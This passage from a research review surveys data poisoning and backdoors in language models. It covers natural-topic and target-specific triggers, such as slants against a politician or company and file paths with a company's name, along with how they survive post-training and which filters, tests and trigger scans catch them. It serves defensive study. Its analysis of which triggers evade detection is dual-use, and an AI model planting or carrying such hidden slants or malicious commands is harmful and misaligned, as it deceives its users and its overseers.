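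This supports the trade-off argument's claim that contradicting examples weaken a natural trigger, but it doesn't show that ordinary later data contains enough of them. The 520 clean examples about Biden are 74 times as many as Alpaca originally had. Alpaca already had 131 Python instructions, however, and these alone cut the Python attack's success from 29.3% to 17.1%. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can easily add clean programs in popular languages but can't cover every controversial subject.

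The experiment also mixed clean and poisoned examples in a single training run, so it doesn't show how an existing backdoor fades with later training. The same number of clean examples might remove more of the slant if they came after the poisoned ones.

Clean examples about similar topics may do little to remove a slant, since the slant against Biden hardly spread to other politicians. The poisoned model's negative answers rose from zero to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36.0% for Donald Trump. Yan and colleagues didn't test whether fair answers about other politicians would weaken the slant against Biden. The slant spread more between companies, where poisoning the model against OpenAI raised negative answers about DeepMind from 6.2% to 11.5%.

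### Whether a grader would notice the slant

Preference training and RL could correct a slant even if nobody wrote a fair answer about the topic, but only if the model answered a question about the topic during training and the grader preferred answers without the slant. Yan and colleagues didn't run either stage, but they asked GPT-4 to rate the quality of their models' answers from 1 to 10, which gives some idea of what a grader would do.

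| Topic | Clean model | Negative slant | Positive slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 7.3 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI | 7.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Abortion | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

A grader with GPT-4's preferences would often mark down answers slanted against Biden and OpenAI, even without being told that someone had planted the bias. It would be less likely to penalize the positive slants, which lowered scores by one point or less. A human grader might miss both kinds. When Yan and colleagues read the slanted answers, they found the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources. A reward model trained on such human ratings could also fail to penalize it.

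### Positive and negative slants

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, studied a stronger attacker, a company that builds a slanted model and releases it for others to use. This attacker can poison as much of the fine-tuning data as it likes, so they tested a Llama 2 chat model with 5% to 100% of the data poisoned, on the same three topics as Yan and colleagues. They used GPT-5-nano to score how negative the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

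The clean model scored 0.13. Yan and colleagues' method raised the average to 0.37 when the attacker wanted a negative slant, and to 0.48 when each training example gave a normal answer followed by a negative one. When the attacker wanted a positive slant, the average fell only to 0.11.

Yan and colleagues had already suggested one reason: clean models tend to be positive anyway, so they have little room to become more positive. Das and colleagues add that positive text may be harder for the model to learn. For Biden, the positive training answers had a perplexity of 7.24 and the negative ones 5.39. The positive answers also had higher perplexity for OpenAI and abortion. Higher perplexity means the model starts with a lower probability for those answers, so it needs more training to produce them.

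This explanation is hard to reconcile with the clean model's friendly answers, since a model that finds criticism more probable should criticize more. Perplexity also reflects style, so the positive answers may simply have used more unusual wording. The scoring also hides some of the effect, because the scale measures negativity and gives zero to any answer that is "positive, or supportive", so a mildly favorable answer and a glowing one get the same score.

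The earlier results suggest that poisoning can add a positive slant when the clean model isn't already mostly positive. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly. On abortion, poisoning raised the share of positive answers from 35.5% to 73.0%. The same amount of negative poison raised the share of negative answers on abortion less, from 10.0% to 32.0%. For Biden, where the clean model was already positive 82.5% of the time, positive poison added only 10.5 percentage points.

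The direction of a slant probably also affects whether it survives, though none of these experiments tested this. If most ordinary answers about a company are favorable, they contradict a negative slant but not a positive one. An attacker who wants slightly warmer praise for a popular product would gain less per answer, but later training might also correct the slant less.

### Natural inputs that clean data seldom covers

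Some natural triggers recur so rarely that, under the trade-off argument, they are almost like rare strings. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studied them in federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays on many people's devices. In each round, a server sends the current model to some participants, who train it on their own data and return the result. The server then averages the changes. A backdoor that one participant plants has to survive averaging with clean updates, and then further rounds of clean training.

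Earlier researchers had found that simply poisoning one participant's data didn't work, because the clean updates outweighed it. Wang and colleagues made it work by choosing edge cases, their term for inputs with a very low but nonzero probability. They excluded impossible inputs because a defender can detect those more easily. Their text examples included positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, which the poisoned model labeled as negative, and sentences about Athens, which it completed with negative words. Attacks like these succeeded when 0.5% to 1% of participants were hostile.

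This is probably because clean participants seldom have tweets about Lanthimos, so their updates contain few contradicting examples. That fits the trade-off argument, as does the attack's limited reach. Wang and colleagues say that such failures are unlikely to happen often or affect many users, although they can affect small groups severely. The evidence comes from image classifiers and small text models, and clean updates in federated learning only roughly approximate a chatbot's post-training.

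### Dates and later news

A date trigger can be absent from training and still become common in use. If a developer's training data ends in a certain month, it contains no news from the following year, but users will soon ask the model about that news. Clean training on the existing data therefore includes no examples of a normal response to it. By the trade-off argument, a backdoor that responds to future news should survive this training and then fire more and more often.

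*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery et al., 2024) trained models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training cutoff, then fine-tuned them on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The fine-tuning removed this backdoor effectively but worked poorly against simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model tested, so the result may not hold for today's much larger models.

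The backdoor may have faded because the model couldn't sharply distinguish new headlines from old ones. This may be a better explanation than contradicting examples, which can't easily account for the fading. Price and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, and these distinguished past from future events with about 90% accuracy. If a model represents old and new headlines in similar ways, training it to behave well on ordinary inputs may also change how it responds to new headlines. Cao and colleagues gave a similar explanation for short jailbreak triggers.

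A date trigger can also be a fixed phrase, such as "Current year: 2024". Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) compared this phrase with "Discussing OpenAI" and the made-up word "BadMagic" in *CROW*. They trained three models to refuse any request that contained the trigger, then fine-tuned them on 100 clean examples from Alpaca. The table gives the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
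|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 95% → 98% | 92% → 85% | 92% → 92% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 99% → 77% | 91% → 1% | 92% → 59% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 55% → 20% | 93% → 53% | 58% → 52% |

The rare string survived better than either natural-looking phrase in every model. A random sample of 100 Alpaca examples would be unlikely to contain either phrase, so their recurrence there probably didn't cause the difference. Placement may have contributed, because the researchers inserted "BadMagic" at random points in the request and put the two natural-looking phrases at the beginning.

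The pattern didn't hold for another planted behavior, in which the model insulted the user. In the larger Llama model, "BadMagic" fell from 74% to 24%, while "Discussing OpenAI" fell only from 82% to 52%. In the Mistral model, "BadMagic" rose from 92% to 99% and "Discussing OpenAI" fell from 73% to 20%. How natural a trigger looks therefore appears to be a poor guide to how well it survives later training.

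We also can't learn much about topics from these phrases. In the experiments, "Discussing OpenAI" came before unrelated requests, such as one to name two types of desert, so the model could learn to respond to those exact words without responding to real conversations about OpenAI.

### A dedicated defense is not ordinary training

Min and colleagues also tested a trigger closer to real use, the name "Joe Biden" within an instruction. Their defense, CROW, cut the trigger's attack success rate from 89.10% to 3.52%. For a topic-based slant against Biden, planted with Yan and colleagues' method, CROW cut the attack success rate from 38.09% to 0.58%.

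CROW is based on the observation that a model's internal representation of text normally changes smoothly from one layer to the next, but a trigger causes abrupt jumps. It fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples while slightly disturbing the input embeddings and penalizing large jumps between layers. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but must choose to use CROW, because ordinary post-training has no such penalty. Min and colleagues didn't report how plain fine-tuning affects either of these two backdoors, so the fall to 3.52% doesn't show that ordinary later training removes name-triggered ones.

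Das and colleagues got a very different result when they applied CROW to slants planted with Yan and colleagues' method. The average negativity score rose from 0.37 to 0.39 for the normal version and fell from 0.48 to 0.44 for the version that added a negative answer to an ordinary one. The models' accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 40% and 33%, respectively.

The amount of poison may explain part of the disagreement. Min and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data, while Das and colleagues poisoned at least 5%. For the normal version, CROW lowered the average score from 0.40 to 0.33 with 5% of the data poisoned but raised it from 0.39 to 0.46 with all of it poisoned. The measures also differ, since Min and colleagues counted successful attacks and Das and colleagues averaged a score.

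The topic alone doesn't determine whether a slant survives. Das and colleagues also planted slants using answers that the Llama model wrote, rather than answers from GPT-4. With all the data poisoned, CROW reduced the score of one such slant against OpenAI from 0.58 to 0.10, while the score of the GPT-4 version rose from 0.49 to 0.58. A defender who removes one slant about a company therefore can't assume that the same treatment will remove another.

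### How little of the premise researchers have tested

To test the premise that later training corrects natural triggers, researchers would have to plant a response to a name or topic, run realistic clean training afterwards and count how many of the clean examples contradicted the planted response. None of the experiments in the table does all three.

| Study | Natural trigger | Clean training after the poison |
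|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Film title, product name | None |
| Wan and colleagues | Names and ordinary phrases | None |
| Yan and colleagues | Politician, company, abortion, Python | None; clean examples mixed in with the poison |
| Wang and colleagues | Tweets about a director, sentences about a city | Updates from clean participants |
| Price and colleagues | News after the training cutoff | Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless examples |
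| Das and colleagues | Politician, company, abortion | Dedicated defenses only |
| Min and colleagues | Politician's name; fixed phrases | CROW for the name; CROW or 100 clean examples for the phrases |

In the closest test of a topic trigger, Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted a preference for one product over another, such as a brand of printer, during pretraining. The preference was still measurable after SFT and DPO. This goes against a simple version of the trade-off, in which a natural trigger can't survive post-training. It may still fit the version in which post-training removes a trigger through examples that contradict it, because general conversations about helpfulness and safety would seldom compare those printers.

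That experiment stopped before RL. Hu and colleagues did train their poisoned agents with RL, but their natural trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which general training data would rarely include. For a common name or topic, the evidence therefore supports only a conditional prediction. A slant will probably weaken if later training includes many fair answers to the questions that trigger it, but may well survive if the later data merely mentions the subject.

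## Triggers that are rare in training data but common at the target

The trade-off argument also depends on triggers that are rare in training data being rare in use. A target-specific trigger, such as the name of a company's internal directory, is rare in training data but common at the target. An attacker who chose such a name would face few contradicting training examples and wouldn't need to deliver the trigger.

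### The frequency ratio

The frequency ratio compares how common a trigger is in the two places:

r = q / t

q is the trigger frequency in the victim's inputs, and t is the share of later training examples that contain the trigger. r is far above 1 when a trigger is rare in training but common in the victim's inputs. The table shows three cases with invented frequencies. The victim sends 10,000 requests a day, and the model's SFT set has 2.1 million examples.

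| Trigger | q | t | Ratio | SFT examples with the trigger | Requests per day with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 |
| Popular topic | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2,100 | 10 |
| Organization's directory name | 30% | 1 in 10 million | 3 million | 0.2 | 3,000 |

The popular topic fits the trade-off argument, because up to 2,100 SFT examples could correct the planted response. The directory name appears in 3,000 requests a day, but there is an 81% chance that no SFT example contains it.

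The random string has the same ratio as the popular topic, although the two pose quite different threats. The ratio means little when both frequencies are close to zero. A high ratio can also mislead, as with a name that appears in every request and in 1 of every 1,000 training examples. Its ratio is 1,000, but 2,100 SFT examples could still contradict the poison. The ratio is useful for finding suspicious triggers, but a defender also needs to look at the two frequencies, q and t, separately.

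If a search of 2.1 million training examples finds no instance of the trigger, the 3/n rule used for chat logs puts an upper limit of about 1.4 per million on t, the trigger's rate in the training data. A name that appears in 30% of the target's requests is then at least 210,000 times as common there as in the training data.

The ratio also changes with each stage of training. Suppose the organization fine-tunes the model on 10,000 records of its own work, which its engineers have checked. About 3,000 of them would contain the directory name, so the ratio for that stage falls to 1. The organization would be supplying contradicting examples without knowing about the trigger, provided the records include tasks where the planted behavior could have appeared.

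### Early attacks on particular users

Researchers aimed poisons at specific groups of users before today's chatbots existed. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned programs that suggest the next piece of code as a developer types, to make them suggest insecure settings such as ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns in the data it encrypts. In the targeted version of the attack, the programs did so only in files from a chosen company, developer or repository (a project's collection of code).

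Such files often share text that is rare elsewhere, such as a copyright notice, an author's name or the name of an internal module. In most of the repositories that Schuster and colleagues tested, one to three such features were enough to cover a very high share of the files, so q, counted by file, was close to 100%.

One targeted attack on a model based on GPT-2 raised how often ECB was the top suggestion in the chosen repository from 0% to 73%. ECB was almost never the top suggestion in other repositories. An untargeted attack reached 100% everywhere, so the targeted attack was less reliable in this comparison. The 73% was measured after poisoning without any later clean training, so it doesn't show whether the attack would survive such training.

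The full trigger occurs only when a developer working in the target's files is also choosing an encryption mode. Counting every file would therefore overstate both the harm and how much clean data would correct the model, as in the example of Python and scanned invoices. If only 1 in 2,000 suggestions in the target's files involves that choice (an invented figure), the full trigger occurs in 0.05% of those suggestions.

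A target-specific trigger can also be a type of request. For research assistants, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* suggests requests for references. But general training data probably contains many of these requests too, so the ratio of target frequency to training frequency would be far lower than for an internal directory name.

### File paths that contain a company's name

The strongest evidence that a target-specific trigger can last through post-training comes from Hu and colleagues, whose poisoned command-line agents were discussed earlier. Besides the row of unusual punctuation marks, they tested file paths containing the word "anthropic", as paths on that company's machines might. Both triggers were meant to set off the same malicious download.

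They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data. SFT made five passes over about 144,000 examples, half or slightly fewer of which involved terminal commands or code. DPO used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and RL used 200 command-line tasks. The simulated attacker could add documents to the pretraining data but knew nothing about these later stages.

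Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poison document. One states the rule linking the trigger to the command, in prose that looks like ordinary technical writing. The other demonstrates the rule through invented conversations in which an assistant follows it. The table gives success rates after RL, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Poison | Path, at least once in 32 tries | Path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
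|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | States the rule | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Demonstrates it | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | States the rule | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 1.7 billion | Demonstrates it | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | States the rule | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 4 billion | Demonstrates it | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

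In the largest model, the path succeeded about nine times as often as the rare string when one success in 32 tries was enough, and 28 times as often on single tries. The 32-try measure understates the gap because the path's rate is already close to 100%.

The results varied widely between training runs. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the 32-try rate for paths ranged from 24% to 84%. In the largest model it stayed between 88% and 97%, although the single-try rate still ranged from 37% to 62%. Success rose with model size for both triggers, but three small models are weak evidence of what would happen in a model hundreds of times larger.

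The largest model still responded to the paths after post-training. The 32-try rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. It averaged 30.2% before SFT because the base model hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the tests, so that figure can't serve as a baseline for measuring persistence. SFT may have weakened the planted association while also teaching the model the format it needed to act on it.

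The models also responded to paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After SFT, the largest model's 32-try rate was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on paths from those documents. For this backdoor, q should therefore include every path containing the company's name, which makes the trigger much more common than any single path.

### How much poison the attack needed

The attack used a lot of poison, roughly half a million documents at 0.1% of the data. With the rare string in the largest model, reducing the poison to 0.01% (50,000 documents) cut the 32-try rate from 20.0% to 0.8% in single training runs. At 0.0005% (2,500 documents), the rate was 1.4%. The apparent rise is probably noise, and the single-try rates were only 0.04% and 0.07%.

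Low doses worked less well with paths, but the tests were also less complete. Hu and colleagues ran each test once and gave the smaller models less pretraining data. With 250 poisoned documents, no model produced the command. With 2,500, the 0.6-billion-parameter model never did, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model did on 0.2% of prompts after SFT and none after RL. They did not test paths with 2,500 documents in the largest model, where the attack would have been most likely to succeed.

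We therefore don't know whether the path's advantage persists at doses that an outsider could more easily plant. Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents doesn't answer this question, because their model only had to produce gibberish and did not go through post-training. The model here had to remember a particular command and use it in a format it had not seen during pretraining.

How the attacker wrote the poison mattered even more than the trigger. In the largest model, poison that paired paths with demonstrations succeeded on 3.2% of prompts in 32 tries, less than poison that paired the rare string with stated rules. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite the response pattern a demonstration teaches but don't correct the belief a stated rule gives the model.

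That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The demonstrations used 32 chat formats, none of them the one used in post-training, so the model may have failed to apply the pattern in the new format. The stated rules also appeared in 50 document styles, and the demonstrations in only 20. Demonstrations can teach other behaviors that survive clean training, as they did when Zhang, Rando and colleagues used them to plant their gibberish backdoor.

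### Why the comparison doesn't isolate frequency

Every test prompt contained its trigger, so the 92.7% and 10.5% figures don't depend on how often people use the triggers in real life, and the gap between them doesn't show that common triggers work better than rare ones. A difference in t could have affected the results, but probably didn't. The appendix lists the post-training datasets but reports no search for paths that contain the company's name. Such paths are unusual enough that the data probably contained few or none, and the row of punctuation marks would be just as rare.

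If so, the later training data had few or no examples that contradicted either trigger, and the experiment doesn't test whether contradiction removes a natural trigger. The result still matters for the fourth premise because it shows that a response can survive when later data seldom or never contains its trigger, even if a victim might type that trigger every day.

The gap between the two triggers must have other causes, and the most obvious is the difference in tasks. The path prompts were requests to set something up, for which downloading and running a script can be a reasonable answer, so the planted command resembled what the user wanted. The rare-string prompts were requests for unrelated work on files, logs, processes and disks, so the planted command had to replace a completely different one. Hu and colleagues had removed download, installation and setup requests from the rare-string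 set because these might act as triggers on their own.

The triggers also differ in form and meaning. A path contains a real word, which also appears in ordinary text about the company or about the "anthropic principle" in cosmology, while the rare string is one punctuation mark repeated ten times. The path trigger is also a family of strings, so the model may learn a more general response than it would from a single fixed string.

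The trigger's position is a less likely explanation. In the main test, the rare string came in a block of text after the request, whereas the path was part of the request. When Hu and colleagues put the rare string at a random point in the request, the largest model's 32-try rate was 12.5%, compared with 10.5% in the main test. Even then, the string was unrelated to the task, while the path told the agent which file to use.

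How common a trigger is may still make some difference. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety classifiers, found that more common triggers helped the attack but were not required.

The false-trigger tests did not include setup requests with a path that lacked the company's name, so they don't show whether the trigger is specific to the target. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the command on 300 ordinary command-line requests, and they produced it on at most 0.06% of tries on the rare-string tasks without the string. If they also produce it for other companies' paths, the attack would reach more people and be easier to discover.

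The choice of tasks also limits how far the 50.9% applies to a real organization. Suppose 3,000 of its 10,000 daily requests contain such a path, but only 5% of those are setup requests (again invented figures). If the backdoor fires at the measured rate but only on setup requests, it would run the attacker's command about 76 times a day. If it fires at that rate on all requests with a path, the total rises to about 1,500. An attacker using the rare string, which works on 1.8% of tries, would need to deliver it about 4,200 times a day to match even the lower figure. Hu and colleagues tested only invented paths, so they don't estimate how often real requests contain such paths.

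### What happens when the trigger does recur

Other experiments test contradiction more directly, though none combines it with a realistic training pipeline. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that made six models switch language, write in capitals or repeat a fixed sentence, among other behaviors. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the samples contained that backdoor's trigger followed by the original, normal text. They trained a control model on the same kind of text without triggers.

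The contradicting samples suppressed the targeted backdoor, while the control training left the backdoors working. Suppression took only about two contradicting samples for every five poisoned samples that had planted the backdoor. This is good evidence that contradiction matters, since the two versions differed in little else. However, twenty steps are too few to rule out drift, which weakened backdoors in longer runs elsewhere.

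The same experiment also suggests that a backdoor can be corrected without its trigger recurring. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched to German also suppressed the one that switched to French, although the French trigger never appeared in the removal data. The effect on other backdoors grew quickly as the share of samples with the removed trigger increased. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of others. Hu and colleagues' planted command is also a fixed string, so it might be as hard to remove by accident. Bouger and colleagues caution that their triggers all looked alike, which may have helped the correction spread.

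*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used triggers closer to a company's directory name. The agents misbehaved when the context mentioned a place such as Reykjavik or a network address in a particular range. They also misbehaved in response to certain languages or a formal style. If an assistant receives the user's location with every message, "Reykjavik" would appear in every message from that city, even if the assistant's training data hardly mentions the place.

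When Huang and colleagues trained the agents on examples that paired a known trigger with normal behavior, the planted action disappeared in 37 of 40 runs and fell to 1% or 2% in the other three. Target-specific triggers therefore last because ordinary training data doesn't contain the examples that would correct them, not because they are inherently hard to correct. They did not vary the number of corrective examples, so their results don't show how few would be enough.

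*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) did vary the share of clean responses. It studies inoculation prompting, which trains a model to show an unwanted trait under a special prompt so that the trait doesn't appear without it. The prompt works much like a trigger. Replacing 5%, 25% or 50% of the responses under that prompt with clean ones reduced the trait in every setup. But the clean and unwanted responses were part of a single training run, as in Yan and colleagues' experiment on Joe Biden, so the results don't show whether the trait would survive later training.

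A trigger that recurs in later training data can even help the attacker if the poisoned model generates that data. In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher, often by matching the teacher's next-token probabilities. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six teachers with backdoors from earlier research into clean students, using the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. The teachers complied with 10% to 93% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but no student complied with more than 6%. Words from these triggers appeared in only about 1% of the instructions, so the students had almost no exposure to the backdoor.

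De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from several words that were each common in the instructions but seldom occurred together. The attack success rate in students reached about 60%. A single trigger word slightly raised the probability of the teacher giving the planted response, though not enough to make it misbehave openly, and the students learned that tendency.

Fine-tuning on an organization's own records should therefore help to remove the backdoor if engineers have checked the answers, because the directory name appears often in those records. If the answers came unchecked from the poisoned model, fine-tuning on them could instead pass the backdoor on to the model that replaces it.

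### An experiment that would isolate frequency

A decisive experiment would keep the trigger and the planted behavior fixed and vary only the number of contradicting examples in later training. The researchers could invent an organization's directory name and confirm that it appears nowhere in their clean data. They would plant one backdoor during pretraining, then copy the poisoned model and train each copy on a different version of the post-training data.

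| Version of the post-training data | Examples that contain the name | What those examples show |
|---|---|---|
| No recurrence | 0 | Nothing |
| Mentions only | 1,000 | Tasks in which the planted command could not have appeared |
| Contradiction | 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 | Setup requests with normal answers |

Every version of the training data should have the same total size and the same number of setup requests, and the requests without the trigger should use another directory name. Otherwise a change in the success rate might come from the extra clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, a model trained on 5,000 poisoned examples never answered in German when a prompt mentioned "Michael", but did so 72% of the time when the training data also included 100,000 clean examples.

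To separate the effect of the trigger's frequency from the effect of its form, the researchers would repeat the whole series with the directory name replaced by a random string in the same requests. They would also test requests with other directory names to measure false triggers. They wouldn't need to vary how often the trigger appears in deployment, because that doesn't affect the model's weights.

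Brief clean SFT without the trigger, before the copies diverge, would teach the model the chat format and provide the starting figure that Hu and colleagues lacked. Starting every copy from the same poisoned model would keep differences between pretraining runs from obscuring the effect of the dose. The researchers would still need to repeat the series on several poisoned models because the results varied so much between runs.

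If contradiction makes natural triggers fade, the success rate should fall as the number of contradicting examples rises, and examples that only mention the trigger should have little effect. If the two kinds of trigger differ only in frequency, the name and the random string should follow the same curve. A difference between their success rates without any contradicting examples would show that form or meaning matters too, and a large fall in both rates under that condition would suggest drift.

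Pretraining would take most of the time. Hu and colleagues took 3.7 days to pretrain their 1.7-billion-parameter model, and about 13 hours for SFT, DPO and RL together. Someone with access to their poisoned models could run the path series without new pretraining, after checking the clean data for the company's name.

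## Checking which triggers filters, tests and scanners would catch

A poison does little damage if someone notices it early, even if it survives training and fires often. Developers can find it in the training data, in tests of the finished model or in its weights, and users can report it after release. Natural triggers get past data filters more easily than rare strings do, but they are much more likely to appear in behavioral tests.

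### Screening the training data

A rare string is easy to search for because the attacker has to repeat it across the poisoned examples. A simple check compares how often each word occurs in new data and in a trusted dataset. Draganov and colleagues found that this check and a language model judge both stop standard poisons, but no filter they tried consistently removed their covert slants.

Counting words can also expose a natural trigger in a small dataset. Yan and colleagues added 520 poisoned examples, which increased the number of examples about Joe Biden 75-fold. A comparison with the original dataset would show this increase. In a pretraining collection with a million mentions of Biden, the same 520 examples would add only 0.05%.

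Looking for unusual text works poorly when the poison reads like ordinary text on a topic. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 topic-based poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones, then tested three anomaly detectors, set to flag 2% of the examples, and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most configurations caught no poison, while flagging 2% of the examples at random would have caught about two poisoned ones.

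Some developers also have a language model rewrite existing examples to produce new training data. Rewriting can remove odd characters and formatting, but a faithful paraphrase keeps the subject. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the trigger was any content about AI. With each of three language models doing the paraphrasing, at least 99.58% of the examples kept the trigger after paraphrasing and a filter against leaked test questions. Without rewriting, this trigger succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 86.4% for invisible characters.

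### The chance that a test contains the trigger

Suppose a developer tests a model on n prompts drawn independently, and a share q of such prompts contain the trigger. Each prompt lacks the trigger with probability 1 − q, so all of them lack it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one contains it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Trigger frequency in test prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 1 million prompts |
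|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

If a trigger occurs in a fraction q of prompts, a test needs about 3/q randomly sampled prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. For a name that occurs in one prompt in 10,000, that is about 30,000 prompts, which a large developer can easily run. For a string that occurs in one prompt in a billion, it is about 3 billion.

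The q in this formula is the trigger's frequency in the test prompts, which may differ greatly from its frequency in deployment. A company's directory name could appear in 30% of that company's requests but in none of the developer's tests. If the company tested the model on 20 of its own requests, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one contained the name. Anyone who deploys a model for a narrow purpose should therefore test it on real requests from that deployment.

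### Why containing the trigger is not enough

For a test to reveal a backdoor, the prompt must also allow the planted behavior, the model must show it, and the person or program grading the answer must recognize that the answer is wrong.

Suppose one test prompt in 10,000 mentions a politician, and 30% of those ask for open-ended discussion. The poisoned model slants 44.5% of its answers to these open-ended prompts, the rate Yan and colleagues measured for Biden, and graders flag one slanted answer in ten. The other figures are invented. A set of 10,000 prompts has a 63% chance of mentioning the politician but only a 1.3% chance of producing a flagged answer. If the backdoor instead produced gibberish whenever the politician was mentioned, the chance of a flagged answer would be nearly 63%, because any grader would notice gibberish.

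A single flagged answer may not reveal the poisoning either. Yan and colleagues' unpoisoned model was often negative about Donald Trump, so a negative answer about a politician isn't suspicious by itself. To find a slant, testers need to ask the same questions about several people and compare the answers with those of a clean model.

The same number of prompts is far more effective if testers choose the topics in advance. For example, they could ask ten open-ended questions about each of 1,000 public figures. If the attacker's target is on the list and the model slants 44.5% of its answers about that person, the chance of at least one slanted answer is 99.7%. Testers could not make a comparable list for triggers that are random strings.

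Tests can also expose a backdoor even if they don't contain its trigger. Zhang and Pei measured a false-trigger rate of 0.1% for their longest triggers. At that rate, about ten of 10,000 ordinary prompts would set off the planted behavior.

### Trying candidate triggers one by one

An assessor who can run the model freely doesn't have to wait for the trigger to turn up. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 models that they had backdoored, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models learned to comply with harmful requests, answer in a negative tone, label harmful requests as safe or speak ill of one person. The benchmark assumes that the defender has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model.

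In an online summary of the work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that the defender has to know the behavior because ordinary models have many harmless triggers. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" before a request changes the model's output just as a backdoor trigger would.

In their vocabulary sweep, the researchers added about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behavior followed. The planted trigger, which they included among the candidates, ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and in the top three in 17.

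These figures measure how well the ranking works once the trigger is on the list, but a defender would first have to get it there. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include any particular token only 16% of the time. Trying every token would take about six times as much computation, which is feasible for a single-token trigger. But there are 22.5 billion possible two-token phrases, too many to try this way.

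A token that produces the behavior isn't necessarily the planted trigger. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to drop its refusals, the median random token led to compliance with 53% of harmful requests. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the real trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In two other models, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th.

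Hughes and colleagues also compared three ways of recovering the trigger:

- **Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG)** builds a string step by step, using the model's gradients to make a harmful answer more likely. It recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time.
- **A variant of GCG** also tries to change the model's internal representation of refusal. It also recovered the trigger 0% of the time.
- **A curvature scan** measures how much each candidate token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. Combined with a direct measure of refusal, it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

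Both versions of GCG found strings that made the models comply, but the strings were general jailbreaks. The comparison probably favors the curvature scan because it picks from a list of candidates, which in this work included planted triggers, while the GCG methods had to construct the trigger from scratch. The 42% result also isn't evidence that the scan beats the simple sweep, which ranked the trigger first half the time on a different set of cases.

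### Side effects of crude poisoning

Many of the benchmark's models had visible problems even without the trigger. With the strongest refusal backdoors, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 23% of harmful requests that didn't contain the trigger, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with 45%. Hughes and colleagues point out that a developer would probably not deploy such a model.

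Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to ten percentage points. Refusal backdoors lowered the scores, while backdoors that slanted the model's tone or its view of a person raised them. Scores on three other standard tests mostly changed little. The researchers measured these shifts against the same model after clean fine-tuning, but the benchmark assumes a defender who doesn't have that clean version. A company that trains its own models could make this comparison, but someone who downloads a finished model often couldn't.

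The absence of side effects is weak evidence that a model is clean. Hughes and colleagues used quick, cheap fine-tuning and consider attacks made this way unrealistic, because ordinary checks would probably stop the models before release. A detection method that fails on these models will probably also fail on more careful attacks, but one that succeeds may still miss a well-made backdoor.

The benchmark also shows how the search differs for natural triggers. Several phrases for Joe Biden triggered one backdoor, and in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off up to 97% of the time. A tester could find that backdoor through any of the three names. But the slant against Biden that Yan and colleagues planted in a model hardly spread to other politicians, so testers can't count on related names to reveal a backdoor. The backdoor that made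 a model speak ill of Elon Musk had no inserted string, and Hughes and colleagues call it "invisible to token-level input search".

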